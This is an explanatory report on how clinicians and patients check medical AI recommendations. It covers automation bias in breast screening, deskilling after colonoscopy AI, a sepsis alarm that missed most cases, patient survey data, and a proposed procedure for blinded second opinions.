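PRAIM's software included a "safety net" that worked much like the safeguard of judging first. For the examinations it rated most suspicious, the software gave no indication of this until the radiologist had recorded a reading. If that reading was normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

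The software raised 2,233 such alerts. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of them, or 48%, and these led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though another radiologist also read each examination and might have caught a few.

Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. This spared healthy women needless tests, but if some of the women had cancer, the radiologists trusted their own first reading too much. Eisemann and colleagues expect two to three years of follow-up to show how many of the rejected alerts were correct.

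The "normal" tag worked differently because radiologists could see it in the list of examinations before opening one. They spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged examinations and 30 seconds on those without a confident prediction. One purpose of the tag is to save time on healthy women, but the shorter reading times could also mean that radiologists looked less carefully.

The study's raw counts allow a rough check, because the software also rated the examinations in the group without AI, but the radiologists could not see those ratings. Among examinations that the software rated normal, radiologists found 25 cancers in 107,164 (2.3 per 10,000) when the "normal" tag was hidden, and 20 in 154,891 (1.3 per 10,000) when at least one reader could see it. Some radiologists may have missed cancers because they had seen the tag.

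The numbers are small, however, and the radiologists chose which examinations to read with AI. They also recalled 1.2% of the women with visible "normal" tags, against 1.1% of those with hidden ones, so they were not simply accepting the tag. If the tag did cause omission errors, they amounted to about one missed cancer per 10,000 tagged examinations, while detection in the AI group as a whole rose by about ten cancers per 10,000 women.

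### Why a high acceptance rate proves little

A hospital can easily count how often its doctors follow an AI system, but the count does not show whether they check its recommendations. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations in each of two clinics and is right 90 times in each. Doctors in one clinic check every case carefully and reject the 10 wrong recommendations. Doctors in the other reject 10 more or less at random so that their records show some disagreement. Both clinics would record that doctors followed the software 90% of the time.

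| | Careful clinic | Careless clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations accepted | 90 | 81 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 0 | 9 |
| Correct recommendations rejected | 0 | 9 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 10 | 1 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

To tell the clinics apart, someone has to find out which of the software's recommendations were right. It also helps to know what the doctors thought before seeing them, because a doctor who had already reached the same conclusion did not need to rely on the software.

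Published acceptance rates vary widely. *Guiding Antibiotic Therapy with Machine Learning* examined software that recommends antibiotics for bloodstream infections. Physicians' preferences matched the software's recommendation in 87.8% of cases, and 68.9% of cases involved a change of treatment. The second percentage suggests that the software influenced treatment decisions, but neither shows whether the new treatment was better. Acceptance also varies between doctors. In *Enhancing radiology workflows through collaborative AI-assisted chest X-ray reporting*, a small test outside routine care, two radiologists accepted 68% and 66% of the software's suggested wording, and a third radiologist accepted 41%.

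A low override rate, which developers sometimes treat as a sign of success, can also mean that clinicians are missing the AI's errors. *Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* reports that a method for scoring the AI's confidence reduced overrides from 87.64% to 33.29%, and to 1.7% for predictions with 90% to 99% confidence. The 1.7% rate is excellent if those predictions are nearly always right, but if one in ten is wrong, clinicians are missing most of the errors.

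In two studies outside everyday care, researchers knew the right answers and could check clinicians' decisions against them. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear images before seeing the AI's answer. They disagreed with it in 499 of 1,300 assessments and then accepted its answer in 79.2% of those cases. Their final diagnosis was right in 95.9% of the cases where they accepted the AI's answer (16 were wrong), but in only 31.7% of those where they rejected it (71 were wrong). Clinicians who disagreed with the AI gave up a correct diagnosis in only 13 of the 1,300 assessments.

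In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) tested software that their Turkish hospital had used for about 18 months. They asked 231 physicians to look for a collapsed lung on prepared X-rays, first without the software and then with it. Physicians initially answered "no" in 339 readings of subtle cases. After the software's alert, they ordered a CT scan in 211 of these (62.2%) and ignored the alert in the other 128. All the software's answers in the study were correct, so following them could only help, and the study could not detect automation bias.

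The knee patient would therefore learn much more from how often surgeons at her clinic had changed their own plan to match the software's, and how those patients fared, than from hearing that the surgeons follow the software 95% of the time.

### Colonoscopy without AI, after AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in medicine is the fall in detection at Polish clinics after they introduced AI. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres that began using polyp-detecting software in late 2021 as part of a trial (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). They compared examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with examinations from the three months after, on days when the software was off.

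The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. The rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) before AI to 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

Patients in the later period were a little younger than those in the earlier one (median age 59 against 62), which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men (45.4% against 38.0%), which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower in the later period (95% confidence interval 11% to 47%).

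Other explanations are harder to exclude. The study had no comparison centres without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have contributed. The researchers did not know why 37% of the patients had come for a colonoscopy, and the likelihood of finding an adenoma differs between patients with symptoms and those with earlier polyps. The Hospitalist reports that the fall was larger at centres with higher starting rates, which the researchers took as a sign that even highly skilled doctors can be affected. But a centre with an unusually good three months would tend to do worse in the next three anyway.

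The fall may also have mattered less to patients than it seems, because most of the missing adenomas were probably small. Endoscopists found about six advanced adenomas, the type most likely to become cancer, per 100 colonoscopies in both periods. They found six cancers before and eight after. The study was too small to rule out a change in either.

A change in attention seems more likely than a loss of skill, because three months is a very short time to lose a skill built up over 27 years. An endoscopist who gets used to a box appearing around each polyp may search less actively on days when no box will appear.

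A Norwegian trial supports this reading but does not prove it. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The researchers counted the colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

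| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither the inexperienced nor the experienced endoscopists did significantly worse after using AI than before. The inexperienced endoscopists found more polyps while using AI, but after adjustment for differences between patients, almost none of that gain remained once they stopped using it. Among the experienced endoscopists, three improved and three got worse.

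The Norwegian trial is not a straightforward replication. It did not count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which may be the ones the Polish endoscopists missed, and three of the inexperienced endoscopists performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. More importantly, the Norwegians had stopped using AI, while the Poles were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may therefore be temporary. They describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, although the experience doctors gain over three years could hide a loss of skill.

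An independent adviser would be in the same position as the Polish endoscopists. For example, a surgeon might use planning software every day and set it aside only to give second opinions. If the Polish finding is right, those opinions, made without the software's usual prompts, may be worse than the surgeon's ordinary work.

Part-time use could cancel out the benefit of AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* reports that, across 17,604 colonoscopies, endoscopists found adenomas in 29.5% of patients with AI and 27.3% without it, but the gain did not extend to advanced adenomas. If a clinic gained 2.2 percentage points when the AI was on and lost 6 when it was off, it would have to use AI in about 73% of examinations to break even. With the pooled gain of 8.1 points that Budzyń and colleagues cite from 20 randomised trials,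 the break-even point falls to about 43%. Both calculations assume a 6-point fall that nobody has yet confirmed.

### Software that decides without a clinician

With an autonomous system, the rule for when to involve a clinician matters more than anyone's reading habits. In eye screening with systems such as IDx-DR, patients are referred to a specialist only if the result is positive. Sánchez describes a trial of one such autonomous system in 900 people with diabetes. The system detected 87.2% of those with the eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it.

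If 1,000 people take such a test and 100 of them have the disease, the software refers 87 of the 100, along with 84 people who do not have it. About half of the referrals are mistaken, but an eye specialist will correct them. The software tells the other 829 people to come back in a year; 13 of them have the disease, and no clinician looks at those 13 unless they ask.

Patients with a positive result will see a specialist anyway, so a right to a second opinion adds little for them. It could help the 13 patients, but only if something such as blurred vision made them doubt their result.

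Eisemann and colleagues used data from PRAIM, a study of AI in breast screening, to calculate what would have happened if no radiologist had read the examinations the software tagged "normal", which were 56.7% of the total. Screening with AI would still have found 16.7% more cancers than screening without it, and the recall rate would have been 15% lower.

If radiologists had relied on the "normal" tag, they would have missed the cancers of 20 women in the AI group. To find those cancers, they recalled 1,905 women with "normal" tags, so about 94 women without cancer came back for tests for every cancer found. A health service might reasonably decide that this is not worth it, while a woman with a strong family history of breast cancer might reasonably still want a radiologist to look.

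Utah's prescription-renewal pilot cannot yet show how safe fully automated renewal would be, because a practitioner still had to authorise every request in October 2026. The state's acne service allows more automation, but the type of physician review depends on the number of patients, not on how difficult each case is. If the eventual monthly spot checks are random and cover exactly 10% of prescriptions, a wrong prescription has a 1 in 10 chance of being reviewed by a physician, possibly weeks after the patient started using the cream. If the software makes five mistakes in a month, the check has about a 59% chance of missing all of them. Such sampling is a reasonable way to find a common fault in the software, but it protects individual patients poorly.

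In emergencies, software can be more useful for alerting clinicians than for replacing them. Sánchez describes a trial at four American stroke centres in which software checked brain scans for blocked arteries and alerted the whole team by secure message. Treatment to remove the clot began about 11 minutes sooner among the 243 patients who received it. The trial was too small to show whether they recovered better.

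### A sepsis alarm that missed most cases

A bad product can go unnoticed in everyday use. The Epic Sepsis Model warns hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it identified 33% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of the patients it flagged had the condition. It scored 0.63 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

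By these percentages, about 66 in every 1,000 patients had sepsis. The model would have flagged 22 of them, missed 44, and raised false alarms about 159 other patients. The evaluation covered a single hospital network, so the model may have done better or worse elsewhere.

Sánchez points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge from them how a model performs across thousands of patients. A nurse might notice that many alarms were false. Missed cases were harder to trace to the software, because doctors who diagnosed sepsis without an alert had no particular reason to think about the missing alert.

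The 44 had no recommendation to take to a second doctor, like the patients whom the racially biased algorithm passed over. A family who saw that something was wrong would have needed a right like the one in Martha's Rule.

Formal complaints about AI in care are only beginning to appear. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol, which reports that NHS Resolution, the body that handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims naming AI as a possible factor. The General Medical Council has also received referrals about doctors who allegedly misused AI. A claim does not establish that AI caused harm, and the number of claims is a poor measure of how often it does, because a patient who was never told about the software is unlikely to blame it. Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI recommendation, and not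 to accept one merely because the software produced it. If the knee patient's surgeon followed that advice, a doctor giving her a second opinion could compare the surgeon's reasons with their own.

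## What patients want, and how they act on AI advice

Patients cannot ask anyone to check software they have never heard of. Surveys show that most people want to know when AI is used in their care, and that most want a clinician to stay in charge. It is much less clear whether they also want an outside clinician's opinion, because the main surveys did not include that question.

### Knowing about the AI and having a say

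In June 2026, Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 3,488 US adults how important it is that a doctor or other provider "tells you if they are using artificial intelligence (AI) in your healthcare". *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports that 72% called it extremely or very important and 7% called it not too or not at all important.

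Half of the sample (1,737 people) also said whether a provider should tell them about six uses of AI. In Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), 81% said yes for making a diagnosis and 81% for analysing scans, compared with 64% for ordering prescription refills and 56% for scheduling appointments. The refill figure is weak evidence of how people view services like Utah's prescription-renewal pilot, because ordering a refill from a pharmacy sounds like paperwork. People might well answer differently about software that decides whether they should stay on a drug.

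The six uses of AI in Pew's survey did not include choosing a treatment, which is what the knee patient's software did. The University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare* describes a November 2025 survey of 3,000 US adults that did include this use, though each person answered only one of three sets of questions. When AI helps to choose treatments or diagnose patients, 54% wanted to give permission every time, 32% wanted only to be notified, and 14% wanted neither.

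Saying yes to a pollster is easy, but a hospital that asks permission for each of a dozen AI tools might soon get the habitual consent that Ploug and Holm worry about. Still, patients outside the United States also want to be told. AuntMinnie's *Most patients want to know if AI being used for imaging reports* describes a similar result from a team led from Beaumont Hospital in Dublin.

Patients' knowledge falls far short of these wishes. In Pew's survey, 16% said that a provider had used AI in their care, 37% said that none had, and 46% were not sure. Among those who said yes, 22% felt they understood extremely or very well how the provider had used it, which is fewer than 4 in 100 of all adults.

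Among people with a postgraduate degree, 25% reported AI in their care, compared with 11% of those with no more than a high school diploma. Doctors who treat the more educated patients may use more AI, or those patients may be better at finding out about it. If they are better at finding out, a right that depends on knowing about the AI would favour patients who already find it easier to get second opinions.

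### Keeping a clinician in charge

Hospital patients generally like the idea of AI helping with diagnosis. In *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients*, a survey of 12,652 patients published in 2025, 62.0% had a positive view of facilities that use AI this way. Refractor's *AI in Health*, which appears to describe the same survey, reports that 72.9% wanted AI to assist while clinicians made the final decision. Only 4.4% supported diagnosis by AI alone, and 6.6% were happy with a diagnosis made without AI.

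*Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care*, a review, found nine studies that compared care from AI, from a physician, or from a physician using AI. Most cancer patients preferred a physician using AI. In one of the studies, 166 of 199 patients chose AI-assisted screening. Some patients were willing to trust AI alone, particularly if it was more accurate.

Most of these people wanted a clinician to decide. The knee patient already has that, even if her surgeon only glanced at the screen and agreed, but people who ask for it probably imagine a more careful surgeon.

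### An opinion from someone else

No published survey appears to include a direct question about whether patients want an outside clinician's opinion on an AI recommendation. Neither Pew's nor Michigan's published questions cover this. The German survey in which 94% of patients wanted a second opinion was about doctors' advice.

BenefitsPRO's *Most patients cautiously willing to trust medical AI but expect human oversight* (2026) reports that 89% of patients in an international survey favoured a clear "escalate-to-human" option. But the human who answers may work for the service that runs the AI, in which case the patient would be getting human review rather than a second opinion.

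Between November 2019 and February 2020, before today's chatbots existed, researchers at the Mayo Clinic held 15 focus groups with 87 people, none of whom reported that AI had affected their own care. Richardson, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, report that participants wanted to be able to dispute an AI recommendation or correct it if they thought it was wrong. One wanted to see what the AI was observing about them so they could correct mistakes. A second opinion would not correct those mistakes if the adviser worked from the same faulty record.

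Some participants also wanted their own clinicians to give "second opinions" on the AI's recommendations, but Ploug and Holm would not count these as independent. The groups were unusual, since 93% of participants were white and almost half had worked in health care. The groups show that patients can come up with the idea of a second opinion on AI, but not how many would want one.

### What people would give up for a human

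In choice experiments, participants choose between imaginary services that differ in several ways, which makes it harder for them to ask for everything at once. Researchers then use the choices to estimate how much each feature matters to them.

In *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026) asked 3,000 US adults to imagine having a rash that an AI system would diagnose from a photograph. Each person chose between two visits six times. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with a visit where the AI was worse than a general practitioner, they were 19.1 points more likely to choose one where it was as good as a general practitioner, and 32.5 points more likely to choose one where it was better than a specialist.

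Bracic and colleagues conclude that the AI's performance mattered most. That is true over the whole range they offered, but the low end of that range was an AI too poor for anyone to want. If the AI already matches a general practitioner, making it better than a specialist adds only 13.4 points (32.5 − 19.1), less than a clinician's presence adds. On these averages, people would prefer an AI that matches a general practitioner, with a clinician present, to one that outperforms a specialist without a clinician.

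This trade may be unwise if the clinician overrules an excellent system. But the description mentioned only that a clinician was present, so participants may have wanted someone to talk to as much as someone to check the diagnosis. It also didn't suggest that the clinician was independent of the clinic.

Breast screening is a closer comparison, because many programmes already give each woman two human readers. Pearce, Carter and colleagues (2025), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, asked 802 Australians aged 40 to 74 to choose between hypothetical screening programmes. Because Australian screening is free, the researchers measured the value of human readers in waiting time rather than money. Women currently wait about two weeks for results. The table compares each arrangement with two specialists who can both see the AI's results. The last column is a calculation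 from the study's estimates.

| Arrangement | How much sooner results would have to come | How many more radiologists, out of 100, the AI would have to outperform |
|---|---|---|
| One specialist and the AI | 10 days | 14 |
| AI picks out the very low-risk examinations, and specialists read only the rest | 21 days | 29 |
| AI alone | Nearly 40 days | 52 |

Women wait only 14 days for results, so a programme cannot deliver them 21 days sooner. The accuracy gains needed for the last two arrangements are also out of reach, because the choices ranged from AI that beats 75% of radiologists to AI that beats them all, a difference of 25 percentage points. On average, neither speed nor accuracy alone would have persuaded these women to accept AI as a filter or as the only reader, though they might have accepted it in place of one specialist.

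The women were sharply divided, which the averages don't show. About 40% cared mainly about accuracy and had no strong preference about how the programme used AI, 42% were strongly against AI, and the remaining 18% were concerned about it. Any single policy on human readers will therefore disappoint many people.

Only 21% of the women had known that two radiologists already read each mammogram, so most were valuing a safeguard they had just learned about. They may also have overvalued it. In the Swedish trial, screening did not get worse when one radiologist and the software replaced two radiologists for most examinations.

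Pearce and colleagues estimate that introducing AI against women's preferences could reduce participation in breast screening by up to 22%. They also note that few women have dropped out of trials of AI in screening. A woman who rejects AI in an online survey may still go to her appointment when the alternative is no mammogram.

*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 27 studies of this kind. Effectiveness was the most important feature in 17 of 30 uses of AI. This ranking has the same weakness as Bracic's, because a feature looks more important when researchers vary it more widely. Neither Bracic's experiment nor Pearce's can show how much people would pay for a human opinion, because Bracic told participants that every visit cost the same and Pearce left cost out.

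### Chatbots before, after and instead of the doctor

Many patients already get an opinion from AI without a clinic offering one. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, got a similar figure for use in the past year. Use is growing quickly. A later KFF poll (2026) found that 29% of adults used AI for health information at least monthly in May 2026, up from 17% in June 2024.

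West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports results from a survey with Gallup. Respondents were also asked whether they went on to see a provider.

| Survey | US adults asked | Used AI for health | Seeing a clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2026 | 3,488 | 34% | 15% of all adults use chatbots to help decide whether to go |
| KFF, February to March 2026 | 1,343 | 32% in the past year | 58% of those who asked about physical health later followed up with a clinician, and 42% of those who asked about mental health |
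| West Health and Gallup, October to December 2025 | 5,660 | About 25% | 84% of those who had used AI in the past 30 days still saw a provider |

KFF's 58% and West Health's 84% may differ partly because the surveys counted different people. KFF counted people who followed up with a clinician after consulting AI. West Health's figure may also include people who saw their doctor first and asked the chatbot afterwards, and 56% of the recent AI users it surveyed gave research after an appointment as a reason for using AI.

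According to KFF's figures, about 12% of adults asked AI about their physical health in the past year and did not follow up with a clinician, though many may not have needed to. It is more worrying that 14% of recent AI users in West Health's data skipped a visit they would otherwise have made, because of what the AI told them. West Health projects this to about 14 million Americans, but 14% of the 66 million users it reports is only about 9 million.

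In a January survey by Ohio State Wexner Medical Center (2026), 51% of adults had used AI to make an important health decision without consulting a professional, according to Powers Health's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026). That is well above the share who had used AI for health at all in the Pew and KFF surveys. Those two surveys agree closely, so the 51% is probably too high or reflects a very different question.

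Some users could not realistically see a clinician instead. In KFF's survey, 19% of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. A right to a second opinion would help them only if someone else paid and an adviser was available.

Others use chatbots to check their doctors. In Pew's survey, 22% of adults used them to learn more about a diagnosis from a doctor or other provider. Among recent AI users in West Health's survey, 21% turned to AI because a provider had dismissed or ignored them in the past. West Health also found that 46% of people who had used AI for health information felt more confident talking to a provider as a result. A chatbot might help the knee patient return to her surgeon with better questions, which is useful even if the chatbot is wrong about her knee.

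People's use of AI can differ from their stated views about it. In KFF's survey, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools, yet 41% of those who had used AI for health had uploaded test results, doctors' notes or similar records. Likewise, only 4% of recent users in West Health's survey strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information. Patients who say they want a human to check the AI may not wait for that check when a chatbot can answer immediately.

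### When the AI agrees or disagrees with a lay person

Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Difference?*, tested how much a chatbot's answer changes someone's mind, which surveys cannot show. They recruited 81 people, mostly through their own networks. Each participant read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses for each and rated their confidence. They then listened to an AI recommendation and chose again. Half of the recommendations agreed with the participant's first choice and half contradicted it.

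Participants changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI contradicted them and 1.2% when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no difference.

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The difference in switching is weak evidence of that, because people had no reason to switch when the AI agreed with them. Their confidence is better evidence, because it rose after agreement but barely changed after contradiction. However, the average after contradiction combines people who kept their first diagnosis with people who had just adopted the AI's.

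The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves and used no live AI model, so the result does not depend on how good any particular chatbot was. A current chatbot could answer objections and ask about other symptoms, which might make its advice more persuasive and more useful. The researchers, who are not medical professionals, did not judge which diagnoses were correct, so the experiment measured how much the advice influenced people, not whether it harmed them. In the skin cancer experiment, however, lay people became less accurate when the AI was wrong, especially when it explained its answer.

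The participants were also judging invented patients and did not have to decide whether to see a doctor or accept an operation. The knee patient has more reason to be careful, but a chatbot's agreement with her surgeon could still reassure her too much. If she pastes the surgeon's letter into the chatbot, it may repeat the letter's conclusion, and she may decide she does not need to see another surgeon.

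## How the offer could be made, and when it would help or harm

The best time to offer the knee patient a second opinion is when her surgeon recommends the operation, before she goes home and asks a chatbot. No published trial appears to have tested such an offer from start to finish, but researchers and ethicists have tested or proposed parts of it, and their work suggests a sequence of steps. The order matters because an adviser who has read the software's answer can no longer assess the case without knowing that answer.

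### Telling the patient what the software did

*Artificial intelligence in ultrasound* argues that a patient who knows AI contributed to her scan can ask better questions, seek a second opinion and report errors that others would miss. But according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*, the Stanford law professor Michelle Mello and her colleagues warn that telling patients about every piece of software would be impractical, could overwhelm them and might erode their trust.

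Mello's group starts from the legal test for informed consent, which requires doctors to disclose what would matter to a reasonable patient's decision. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) notes that doctors rarely mention older decision aids, such as automatic readings of heart traces. AI may be different, because 60% of US adults in one survey said they would be uncomfortable if their doctor relied on it.

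Clinicians are less keen on disclosure than patient advocates are. In focus groups described in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, patient advocates wanted patients to be told at the point of care when AI helps to make a diagnosis or treatment plan. Physicians worried about the extra work, and a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also need permission for their choice of suture. The knee patient may well care more about whether a surgeon or a program first decided that she needs an operation than about which suture is used.

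*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* offers a workable way to decide when patients need individual notice that AI is being used. Software that corrects the grammar of a letter a clinician has approved may not require notice, but a risk estimate for a particular patient or an AI-ranked list of treatments does. The knee software belongs in the second group.

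Yu wants the notice to describe what the AI is doing in the patient's care, since "AI is used" tells her very little. For language models, *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* adds whether patient information leaves the institution, how far a human reviewed the output and what remains uncertain. Santangelo and colleagues want patients to hear the clinician's own assessment alongside the software's. An invented example for the knee patient might read:

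> "Software read your X-rays and recommends replacing the knee. I examined you and wrote down the same recommendation before I saw its answer. For patients like you, the software is wrong about 8 times in 100. A surgeon at another hospital can examine you free of charge, usually within two weeks, and will form a view before seeing what the software or I recommended. You will keep your place on our waiting list."

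A surgeon who read the software's answer first would have to disclose that in the notice, and it might be the most useful information there.

*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* allows 60 to 90 seconds for disclosure, including a check in which patients explain in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are. That seems too little time for someone who has just heard that she needs surgery, so she should also get the offer in writing. The main alternative, a general notice in the waiting room or on a consent form, saves time but would not tell her that software recommended her operation.

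### Which cases qualify

A health service cannot provide a second opinion on every AI recommendation. It could reserve the offer for decisions that are serious, hard to reverse, safe to delay and uncertain. The knee replacement meets the first three conditions. It meets the fourth if, for example, the X-ray shows only moderate arthritis or the pain might be coming from the hip.

Judging seriousness by what the software recommends could leave out many of the patients who need help. In their simulation of second opinions on skin samples, Piepkorn and colleagues also compared several rules for choosing which samples to review.

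| Samples that got a second opinion | Wrong final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 47.9% |
| All | 44.8% |
| Those for which the first pathologist wanted one | 45.5% |
| Those that the first pathologist called melanoma | 48.5% |

Reviewing only the melanoma diagnoses did not help, mainly because most errors were diagnoses that were too mild. Similarly, an offer limited to patients for whom software recommends surgery would exclude a woman whose lump it wrongly classified as harmless. Eligibility should depend on the condition doctors are trying to rule out as well as the proposed treatment.

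The pathologists' own doubts were a much better guide. They wanted a second opinion in 43.4% of readings, and reviewing only those readings gave about three-quarters of the improvement from reviewing all of them. But these pathologists worked without AI, which could make clinicians less likely to doubt their decisions, so a service should not rely on the treating clinician's doubt alone.

The main alternative is a fixed list of operations, as in Germany. A list is easy to administer and leaves less room for argument, but it will omit many drugs, diagnoses and decisions not to treat. A service could use a list as the minimum and let patients and clinicians propose other cases.

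### Choosing the adviser and preparing the file

The adviser should specialise in the patient's condition, work outside the team that made the recommendation and gain nothing from performing the operation. A close colleague of the treating clinician may use the same software every day and may hesitate to contradict someone they work with, although consulting them would be quicker and cheaper. Another AI system could be a fallback where no clinician is available, provided the service has measured how often the two systems make the same mistakes.

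The clinic should send the adviser the evidence but hold back the software's answer, any marks it made on the images, and the surgeon's plan. Someone other than the adviser has to remove these, because the adviser would see them while removing them.

Hiding an opinion can be technically simple. In the English breast-screening centres that Cooper and colleagues studied, the computer system could replace the first reader's opinion with the word "Entered". The second reader could still find the opinion in the paper notes, but rarely had time to look.

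The usual alternative, sending everything at once, is simpler and protects the patient if the first surgeon's letter contains an important fact that appears nowhere else. The clinic can also reduce the risk of missing such a fact by sending the letter separately, for the adviser to open after recording a judgement.

### Comparing opinions and settling disagreements

After examining the knee patient, the adviser records a dated recommendation and how sure they are of it before opening the software's answer and the surgeon's plan. The adviser may change their mind if the surgeon noticed something they missed, but the first entry stays in the record. The two clinicians could instead discuss the case from the start, which is faster but leaves no evidence of what each would have advised alone.

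If they still disagree, an arbiter reviews the case. Piepkorn and colleagues' results suggest that where specialists are scarce, using them only as arbiters would still reduce errors. When general pathologists gave the first opinion, 52.8% of diagnoses were wrong. Adding second and third opinions from general pathologists lowered this to 50.1%, while adding both from skin specialists lowered it to 40.7%. With a general pathologist second and a specialist only as arbiter, the rate fell to 46.0%, achieving more than half of the reduction seen with specialists in both roles.

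One alternative to arbitration is to act whenever either clinician is concerned. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* shows the drawback in 99,013 breast screenings. Adding a second reader increased the number of cancers found from 616 to 698, but it also increased false alarms from 2,312 to 2,842, which is six to seven more false alarms for each additional cancer. That may be acceptable when a false alarm leads to more tests, but hardly when it leads to a knee replacement.

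The patient could also choose between the two opinions herself. She should do so when both plans are reasonable and the choice depends on whether she minds pain more than surgery. Santangelo and colleagues would let an informed patient's choice prevail among clinically reasonable options. An arbiter is more useful for questions of fact, such as whether the pain comes from the knee or the hip.

The adviser should explain the result to the patient and give her a written report that includes any opinion the arbiter rejected, and why. Her surgeon knows her better and could do this instead, but might find it awkward to present the case against their own plan.

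Finally, the clinic should record the software's version and output, each clinician's judgement before and after seeing that output, the arbiter's decision, the patient's choice and how she fared. Santangelo and colleagues warn against turning such records into indiscriminate surveillance of clinicians. Recording only the final decision would avoid that but would make it impossible to tell whether the second opinion had helped. EU law will require hospitals to keep an AI system's logs for six months, which is too short to learn how a knee replacement turned out.

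### When the patient cannot wait

A patient with suspected sepsis needs immediate treatment, so the hospital should begin whatever care is clearly necessary while a different on-duty team examines the patient. *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes that when staff postpone consent in an emergency, they record why and complete the consent process as soon as possible. They could postpone explaining the AI's role in the same way.

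Martha's Rule in England already provides this kind of review. According to NHS England's *Martha's Rule Programme March 2026* (2026), hospitals received 13,481 calls between September 2024 and March 2026. About a third (4,336) concerned a deteriorating patient. Of these, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment.

Hospitals calculate early warning scores from signs such as heart rate and temperature. Staff had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about deterioration made between June 2025 and March 2026. In 1,816 of them (81%), the score was too low to trigger a review, yet 1,248 of those calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. A right to call for help can therefore help patients whom a scoring system fails to flag, perhaps including some whom an AI alarm would miss.

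It is unclear how many of these patients would have got the same treatment a little later without the call. NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) describes 524 transfers as potentially life-saving, but the data include no comparison group. The workload looks manageable. In March 2026, the 216 hospital sites that reported data averaged between five and six calls each, although not every ward had introduced the scheme.

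Staff should also be able to call for a review. NHS England classed 60% of staff calls as being about deterioration, compared with 29% of calls from families and 20% from patients. Many of the other calls usefully raised problems such as delayed tests or medication. The important rule for an AI version is that a reassuring score must never be a reason to refuse a review. The main alternative, asking a second AI system, would be faster but could miss anything that neither system had data about.

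### A worked example

An invented example shows how many errors the offer might prevent in non-urgent care. Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 recommendations and 80 are wrong. The treating clinicians correct 30% of these, leaving 56 wrong and 944 right. Every patient then accepts a second opinion.

A blinded adviser, who has not seen the AI's answer, disputes 70% of the wrong recommendations and 8% of the right ones. An adviser who has seen the answer tends to go along with it, and disputes only 30% of the wrong recommendations and 3% of the right ones. In either case, an arbiter settles the disputes and is right 85% of the time.

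| | Blinded adviser | Adviser who saw the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations disputed (of 56) | 39 | 17 |
| Right recommendations disputed (of 944) | 76 | 28 |
| Cases for the arbiter | 115 | 45 |
| Errors the arbiter corrects | 33 | 14 |
| New errors the arbiter introduces | 11 | 4 |
| Errors left | 34 | 46 |

The blinded adviser's second opinions prevent 22 errors, about one for every 45 opinions. But only about a third of the disputes are justified, so a patient whose adviser disagrees with her surgeon should not assume that the surgeon was wrong.

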